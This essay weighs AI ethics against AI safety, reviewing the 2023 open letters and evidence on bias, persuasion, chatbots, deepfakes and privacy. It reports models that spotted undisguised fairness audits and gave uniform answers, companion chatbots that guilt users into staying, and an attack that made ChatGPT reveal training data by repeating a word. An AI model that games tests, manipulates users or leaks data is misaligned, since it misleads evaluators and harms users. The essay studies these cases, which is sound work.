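# Should AI ethics come first? The case for and against putting present harms ahead of other AI risks

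## What AI ethics and AI safety mean, and what it is to put one first

AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, privacy and power in AI systems as people build and use them. AI safety is research and advocacy on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially from highly capable systems. People in both fields want AI to turn out well for society, but they have argued for years, and loudly since 2023, over which problems deserve attention first. People in AI ethics emphasize present harms, those already caused by systems in use, such as biased decisions, manipulation and loss of privacy, while people in AI safety emphasize catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or ruins very large numbers of people.

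### Two research traditions

Outsiders easily confuse AI ethics with AI safety. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought the terms were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the quip exaggerated but truer than he would like. He says his own "true heart" is on the safety side, which matters when he assigns blame for the hostility.

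His division of labour is a reasonable starting point. Researchers in AI ethics study today's technology: bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes and their effect on democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy used to train and run models. Researchers in AI safety mostly ask what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with humanity for control, and how to stop such a system from pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

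The two fields also have different origins. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), AI ethics came out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, though many of its present members came to it through a community that formed around reducing existential risk. Much of that community was shaped by effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available) and longtermism (loosely, the view that people in the far future count as much as people now). Bristow and colleagues see a corresponding difference in values. Safety researchers tend to reason like utilitarians, considering the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give extra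 weight to people who are already the most burdened. The two groups also disagree on a question of fact, which explains much of their dispute over funding and urgency. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It is narrower than catastrophic risk, which includes events humanity would recover from, such as a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, ethicists critically quote a common wording that covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently curtail its potential.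 People in AI ethics sometimes use the word more broadly, for risks that are existential to a particular person or community, and this difference alone can cause misunderstandings.

People disagree about what AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare two definitions. On the broad one, AI safety is all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the narrow one, it deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but work by the narrow one. They argue for taking the broad definition seriously, so that research on bias and privacy counts as safety research. Their reasons are practical, since a field's boundary affects which researchers read each other's work, which projects funders notice and which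 experts governments listen to when writing policy.

Even so, broad definitions of AI safety leave out part of AI ethics. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people a system has already wronged, are not fundamentally about reducing harm. Merging the two fields also wouldn't settle which work should come first. A funder who accepts the broad definition must still choose between auditing hiring software and studying whether models deceive their testers.

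### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Writers often distinguish the two fields by timescale, calling present harms "near-term" and catastrophic risks "long-term". Bristow and colleagues object to both terms. They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate, because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can suggest the people who work on these problems are short-sighted. They also object that "long-term" flatters those who adopt it.

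The second label has also become harder to defend as forecasts have shortened. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious estimate of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By mid-2024 many estimates were under ten years, and he proposed abandoning the terminology. In September 2026, Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

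These forecasts may be wrong. Häggström himself observes that people closer to San Francisco expect shorter timelines, which inside knowledge and shared enthusiasm could explain about equally well. But the label is wrong either way, because someone who fears a catastrophe within five years is making a claim about the near future. A critic who replies that the living matter more than the unborn doesn't address that claim. It is safer to name the harms themselves than to use the label.

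### Three meanings of "necessity"

The statement that AI ethics is a societal necessity can mean at least three things, and each needs different support.

Putting AI ethics first can mean treating it as a baseline duty that a society owes people whatever else it is doing. Protection from unlawful discrimination is a clear example. If a company's software rejects applicants because of their sex, they have a complaint, and the company can't answer it by saying that the money for checking the software did more good elsewhere.

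The claim that AI ethics should come first can also mean that AI ethics is a public good that markets undersupply. A public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot easily withhold from those who do not pay. A published audit that exposes bias in a widely used model roughly fits this definition, because it helps everyone the model judges, including people who have never heard of the audit, and the auditor cannot charge them. Private firms will therefore pay for too few audits, which gives governments and charities a reason to pay for more. But work against catastrophic risk is also a public good, arguably a clearer one, since everyone alive benefits when a disaster is prevented, whoever paid to prevent it. The argument therefore supports public funding for both fields but doesn't show which should come first.

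On the most demanding reading, AI ethics is the marginal priority, meaning that the next unit of money, staff or political effort should go to it. The test is how much difference that unit would make, which depends on the size of the problem, how little effort it already receives for its size (its neglectedness) and how much of it a given amount of extra effort would solve (its tractability).

A city must maintain courts, because without them nobody's contracts, property or liberty is secure, but that doesn't mean courts should get the next pound it spends. Suppose it spends £50 million a year on courts and £1 million on flood defences, and has another £1 million to allocate. The money would shorten the wait for a civil hearing by a few days if it went to the courts, or raise the river wall above the level of a flood that engineers expect about once in thirty years. The city should spend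 it on the wall. This doesn't imply that courts are a luxury, or even that they are less important than the wall, because the city isn't choosing between having courts and having a wall.

The verdict may change if the courts are so short of judges that people sit in jail for years without trial. The city is then failing in its duty, and many would say that it must repair that failure first even if the wall would save more lives. So a duty can decide where the next pound goes, but only while it is unmet, and only for those who think such duties outrank the sum of benefits. Anyone who argues from duty that present harms from AI should come first therefore also has to show that present protections fall below what society owes people and that the shortfall must not wait. More money might not close the shortfall, since some failures of duty call for a judge to enforce an existing law.

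People on the safety side can accept the duty and still rank other things higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, does roughly this in a remark quoted by Häggström. He considers the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but grants that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Calling a threat more serious is still not a claim about marginal priority, because the next pound may be poorly spent on that threat if nobody knows how to reduce it.

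### The letters of 2023 and the replies

The dispute reached the general public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace it, and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

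The first work in their notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a landmark 2021 AI ethics paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March. They endorsed some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". They accused the signatories of ignoring exploited workers and mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

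The letter did address some ongoing harms, despite the charge that it addressed none. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for auditing, liability and keeping decisions on such matters away from "unelected tech leaders". But their central demand was a pause, and the organisers confirmed in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not extend to systems already on the market. The critics were therefore right that the pause would have done nothing directly for someone whom an existing system had wronged.

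Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded similarly to Hinton's own public warnings that spring. They wrote that experts had warned for years of risks that are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future" (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023).

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Read literally, the statement does not rank extinction above bias. The organisers, evidently aware of the earlier criticism, wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel. TIME reported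 that their director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote on Twitter that near-term and long-term risks were both in scope.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day on the website fast.ai, argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, it said, the industry leaders who signed should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If not, it argued, extinction by AI is hardly as urgent as a pandemic, a war or climate change. The argument is embarrassing for executives who signed and kept building AI. It is weaker as a general test of urgency, because a danger ten years away is urgent today if the remedy, such as a flood wall, takes ten years to prepare.

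In June the journal *Nature* joined in with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*. Both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were not neutral. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their stronger objection was that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. They argued that *Nature*'s editors could not know that the risk from AI falls below that limit, but did not claim that it exceeds it. The rule is sound, but it gives little help when nobody can estimate a risk's probability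 to within a factor of a thousand, and it does not determine how much to spend.

Häggström had expected to find safety researchers telling ethicists to keep quiet just as often, but he found few examples. Such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru had called talk of existential risk overblown and said the real story was "regulatory capture".

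### More than two camps

Many researchers belong to neither camp, though letters and replies make the dispute look two-sided. Bristow and colleagues list questions that don't split people neatly into the two camps, including whether recent AI marks a real step change and whether openly released models are dangerous. They note that people combine answers in ways that neither stereotype describes. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, also covers accelerationists, who want faster development; a populist right worried about jobs and corporate power; and people who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. Some safety researchers, such as Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), have publicly argued for discussing present harms as well.

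There are three main positions on priority. Some people hold that present harms come first because they are certain, affect identifiable people and can be reduced with existing remedies. Others hold that catastrophic risks come first because the stakes are far larger and society may not get a second chance. A third group rejects the ranking, arguing that the two kinds of harm have common causes and often common remedies.

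## What is known about bias, manipulation and privacy loss

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AI systems already harm people, but some harms are much better documented than others. Researchers have measured bias most closely, partly because they can easily test for it by changing the name on an application. They have also run large experiments on persuasion, though not on the people the public worries about most, such as lonely teenagers and deepfake victims. On privacy, they have mostly shown what an attacker could do, and nobody has a good count of the people attackers have hurt.

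### How a stand-in for need disadvantaged Black patients

The clearest case of bias involves hospital software rather than a language model. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this sort.

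Its developers needed a measure of patients' need for care that a computer could predict from records. No single number measures health, but insurers record every payment, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the need for care. The algorithm's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

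Cost is a reasonable proxy for need if equally sick people receive equally expensive care, but in this case Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or away from work, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. For example, two people might have the same five illnesses, but one lives beside a clinic and runs up $12,000 in bills, while the other lives two bus rides away and runs up $10,200. An algorithm that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the patient beside the clinic as needier.

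The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer version by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

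Checking only the cost forecasts would not have revealed this, because they were about equally accurate for both groups. Human oversight didn't help much. Doctors had a say over enrolment, but 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that used only the algorithm's score. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

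The researchers reduced the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. They trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost but 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national sample of more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

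This is among the strongest evidence of present harm, but the 46.5% figure comes from a simulation of who would have entered the programme at one hospital. The researchers did not measure how many people became sicker or died because they were left out of it.

### Hiring audits of language models

Language models pose a different problem because developers don't choose a target, such as cost, for them to predict in hiring decisions. A model learns associations between names and occupations from huge quantities of text, and developers then train it further to behave in ways people approve of. Either stage can bias its judgements, so researchers usually test it from outside with a correspondence experiment, in which they submit applications that are identical except for a name suggesting a particular race or sex.

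In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings and asked whether to call each candidate back. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Economists found a somewhat smaller gap, 1.6 points, when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

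Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, likewise found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that developers overcorrected for bias, which is plausible but unproven. Gao and colleagues' account of a reversal since 2023 also relies on a single model for the early period. They point out that a model that prefers Black applicants still treats people unequally.

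The newest audit found less bias in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

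Vohra and Ravikiran also found a reason to distrust simpler audits. When they showed a model four copies of one application under names associated with different races, it ranked all four equal every time. It did the same when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, and after that the models volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time. A company that runs the undisguised test could get a clean result and learn nothing about how the model treats real applicants.

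In hiring, the disguised test could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported, but not in lending or triage. Names are also a limited signal of race, and real applications carry many others, such as schools, addresses and writing style. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warned that such experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of it are as easy to vary as a name.

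General-purpose language models no longer seem to mark down job applicants with Black-sounding names, despite the common claim that they do. That doesn't rule out bias in the products employers buy, which may combine a model with other software and the company's own records.

### Lending, where the results conflict

Audits of lending are less reassuring, though most of them tested older models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took real American mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI for a recommendation. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and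 13.3 for those with low scores.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also found racial gaps in simulated mortgage decisions, and reduced them by a third on average by altering the model's internal representations. These remedies take little effort, but they help only if the lender looks for the problem.

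Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race in their main experiment, which real lenders would not do. They also don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for underwriting. But they still found racial gaps when they signalled race through names or cities. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gaps with newer models, but they also used different applications and questions, so it isn't clear whether the different result comes from the models or the test.

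Bias can also enter before anyone scores an application. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, includes bank statements with incoming payments from people with English and non-English names. On average, the models were 58 percentage points more likely to classify a payment as foreign when the name was not English. A purpose-built agent narrowed the gap to 33 points, and writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in the Latin alphabet also reduced it. A mislabelled payment does not necessarily lead to a refused loan, but if it did, an audit of only the final decision wouldn't show that the label was the cause.

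All these experiments use invented or altered applications. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) instead analysed records of about 80,000 real loans that an American online lender made in 2019 with fully automated pricing. They reasoned that if a lender judges risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return, so a group whose loans earn more is probably paying more than its risk justifies. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

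Women paid too much relative to their risk, while Black borrowers got comparatively favourable terms. The lender's model used neither sex nor race. Coots and colleagues rebuilt it from the same inputs and found that it overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers'. They could correct both errors by adding sex and race to the model, but American fair-lending law forbids lenders to do that. A lender therefore has to choose between ignoring sex and charging women what their risk warrants, and people who care about fairness can reasonably disagree about which is better. The records cover only people who got a loan, so we can't tell from them whether the lender wrongly refused anyone.

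### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American court case on hiring software has not yet established whether the software discriminated. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software. All his applications were rejected, some within minutes. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* recounts his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he said that a rejection early one weekend morning made him suspect a machine had made the decision. He sued Workday in February 2023.

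His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, even if no one intended it to. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, accepting that Workday might plausibly count as an agent of the employers who used its software. On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have the claims thrown out, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reported, though she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that the June decision was not a ruling on the merits. It allows people outside California to sue under that state's employment law, because the plaintiffs say Workday runs the screening from its headquarters there.

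Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that employers make the hiring decisions and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at protected traits. That doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs' argument that the software penalises proxies such as gaps in employment, which are more common among people with illnesses or disabilities. The health-care algorithm was racially biased even though it didn't use race. None of the audits above tested Workday's tools, but the lawsuit may bring out records that outside researchers cannot demand.

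### Persuasion, and where it becomes manipulation

Persuading people means giving them reasons they can weigh, while manipulating them means bypassing their judgement, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting their loneliness. The two overlap in practice, since a persuader can mix good arguments with false ones.

The best measurements concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something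 non-political. They paid large bonuses to the best human persuaders, and let the debaters choose the issues and prepare in advance.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

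The debaters remained 4.1 points behind even after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that restriction and about 12 with it. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well.

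A fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of this is manipulation in itself, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changed minds as accurate ones. How strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. Someone who wanted to mislead people could therefore use the same advantage, and the audience could not be relied on to notice. In earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so the more promising remedies are for developers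 to train models for accuracy and restrict deceptive uses.

The AI's average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, when the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, whereas a campaign has to get people to read its messages. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments can't show that.

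### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, come closer to manipulation because their makers profit when lonely people keep talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made adults stay much longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One wellness app used none of these tactics, so they are a design choice that developers can reverse.

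Keeping an adult talking for a few more minutes is at most a minor harm, but some lawsuits allege that chatbots caused the deaths of teenagers. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, filed a similar suit against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

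These cases are strong evidence that chatbots have responded badly to some children in crisis. They can't show how many children chatbots have harmed or how many have found help through one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But most of these people may have been in distress before they opened the app.

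In a four-week trial of nearly a thousand adults, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who chose to use the chatbot more also ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Because participants decided how much to use it, loneliness could just as easily have caused the heavier use. For minors, the obvious remedies are age limits and reliable handling of crises, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. Nobody has yet shown how much such measures reduce self-harm.

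### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake manipulates a picture of the victim, who may never have used an AI system. Someone uploads an ordinary photograph, and an image model replaces the clothed body with a plausible naked one. This used to take skill but now takes about a minute. The harm is easier to attribute than in the chatbot cases because the fake image itself harms the person it shows, whatever else follows.

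Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight said they knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in seventeen said they had been targeted themselves. Survey answers like these can be wrong in either direction. Some victims never learn of the images, and others don't want to mention them.

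In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and used a broad definition of "sexualised". It could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented, so the figure is a poor count of victims, but it does show how quickly one widely available tool can produce such material.

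San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen "undressing" websites in August 2024, saying the sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months. At least one woman sued xAI, Grok's developer, in January 2026 over images of herself. Developers can block such requests and platforms can remove the pictures, but neither can delete copies that people have saved. Blocking is harder with openly released models, because users can run them on their own computers without a filter.

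### What models memorise and infer about people

Language models can memorise private information in their training data and later reveal it. Developers train a model to predict the next word in billions of passages. The model usually learns general patterns, but it can also store passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times. Anyone who finds the right prompt can then retrieve a stored passage, including any address or phone number in it.

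Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes began copying out that data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing people's contact details. OpenAI has since blocked that trick, but models still memorise training data. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, though it had not memorised most of the books they tested.

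Famous books appear online far more often than a private person's phone number does, so that result exaggerates the danger to most people. Developers can reduce the danger by deleting duplicates from the training data. A stronger protection, differential privacy, adds enough noise during training that no single record can change the model much, but it usually makes the model less capable. Researchers have repeatedly shown that extraction is possible, but it is not known how often criminals or stalkers do it.

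A model can also infer facts that nobody has written down. A comment about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn" suggests that its writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. People had labelled the traits beforehand, so the test covered only those that a person could find in or around the text. Accuracy would presumably be lower for users who reveal less.

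The low effort required matters more than the accuracy, because a determined person could always have pieced together a stranger's life from old posts, but it was rarely worth the hours. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and matched pseudonymous accounts to identities. At best, they found about two-thirds of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches they made were correct. Deleting names does little to prevent this, because the clues are scattered through ordinary sentences. People who depend on a pseudonym, such as whistleblowers or victims of domestic abuse, have the most to lose. As with memorisation, though, the evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations and not from counts of attacks.

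### Face recognition

Face recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It then searches a database for the closest match and reports it if the similarity passes a set threshold. A looser threshold produces more false matches, and a stricter one misses more of the people the operator is looking for.

Clearview AI built its database by collecting more than 30 billion photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, and it sells searches of the database to police forces and other agencies. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the Netherlands, argued that European law does not apply to it. Britain's regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, but it was October 2025 before a tribunal ruled that the regulator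 had the power to do so. Fines do little to protect people's privacy while a company abroad can dispute or ignore them and keep the photographs.

Face recognition software also harms people by misidentifying them. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The commission said that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers because of false matches, and that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

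A system can do this even when it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a chain's cameras compare 10,000 customers a day with a list of suspected shoplifters and wrongly match one in a thousand. Staff will get ten false alerts a day. If two people on the list also come in and the system catches both, ten of that day's twelve alerts will be for innocent people. Requiring staff to check each match before approaching anyone would prevent some of the harm, but only if they are willing to doubt the system's matches.

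### Why totals are hard to state

People often use incident databases to put a single figure on present harms. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of alleged harm from the press and the public. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

That is a count of reports, and one report can describe a single pupil whose classmates faked a picture of her or an algorithm that scored millions of patients. The increase could mean that AI caused more harm, that more people used AI, or that journalists wrote about it more. The databases also miss many of the harms in this section because the people affected may not know about them. A patient whom a hospital never offers extra care doesn't know there is anything to report, and Mobley sued only because he noticed the time on an email.

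The audits, by contrast, measure unfairness precisely, but mostly in made-up cases, and nobody knows how many real decisions each model makes. So multiplying a gap found in an experiment by the number of job applications in a country would give a large figure with very little meaning.

Researchers also rarely compare an AI decision with the human one it replaced, even though human decisions are often unfair too. Bowen and colleagues did. After accounting for credit risk, they found that real lenders charged Black and White borrowers similar interest rates, whereas the language models charged Black borrowers more when told their race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that applicants' risk explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. Replacing those lenders with an unadjusted language model like those Bowen and colleagues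 tested could therefore make lending less fair. In hiring, Gao and colleagues' results suggest that some newer models would at least not reproduce the preference for White applicants that employers have shown.

The best comparison would randomly assign real people to a human or a machine. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, did this for job interviews with 70,000 applicants, and those interviewed by an AI agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and human recruiters made every final decision. The experiment therefore tested AI as an interviewer, not as the judge of who gets the job. Sexual deepfakes need no such comparison because they don't replace a human decision, so their harm is additional. But for hiring, lending and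 health care, even a complete count of unfair AI decisions would not show whether people were better or worse off than when humans made those decisions.

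## The argument that present harms come first

People who want present harms put first tend to make a moral argument about what a society owes the people AI systems are already hurting, and a political argument about who gains when the industry's own executives and researchers warn of extinction. Critics often make both in the same essay, but a reader can accept either without the other.

### Five premises

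No critic sets out the moral argument as a numbered list. Its parts recur, though, in the reply to the pause letter that DAIR published in 2023 and in essays written since:

1. The harm is certain and under way. Gebru and her co-authors called it "real and present", and contrasted it with the "hypothetical risks" in the pause letter.
2. It falls on people with little power to avoid it. Their examples include immigrants facing automated border controls, gig workers struggling to pay their bills, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.
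3. Remedies exist. Governments can make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.
4. Nobody may trade people's rights for speculative gains, whether the gain is a promised utopia or an avoided apocalypse.
5. Institutions that cannot govern today's systems will not be able to govern stronger ones.

Powerlessness and rights support a baseline duty because they give people a claim to protection. The availability of remedies and the claim about institutions support marginal priority because they concern how much good additional effort would do. Certainty strengthens the case for both but isn't enough to establish either.

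### What certainty adds

People can know that a harm is happening without knowing how large it is. Suppose a regulator can either stop a harm that will definitely ruin 1,000 people or remove a 1% chance of one that would ruin ten million. Removing the chance spares 100,000 people on average, so the regulator would need a very strong preference for stopping harms that are sure to happen to choose the first option.

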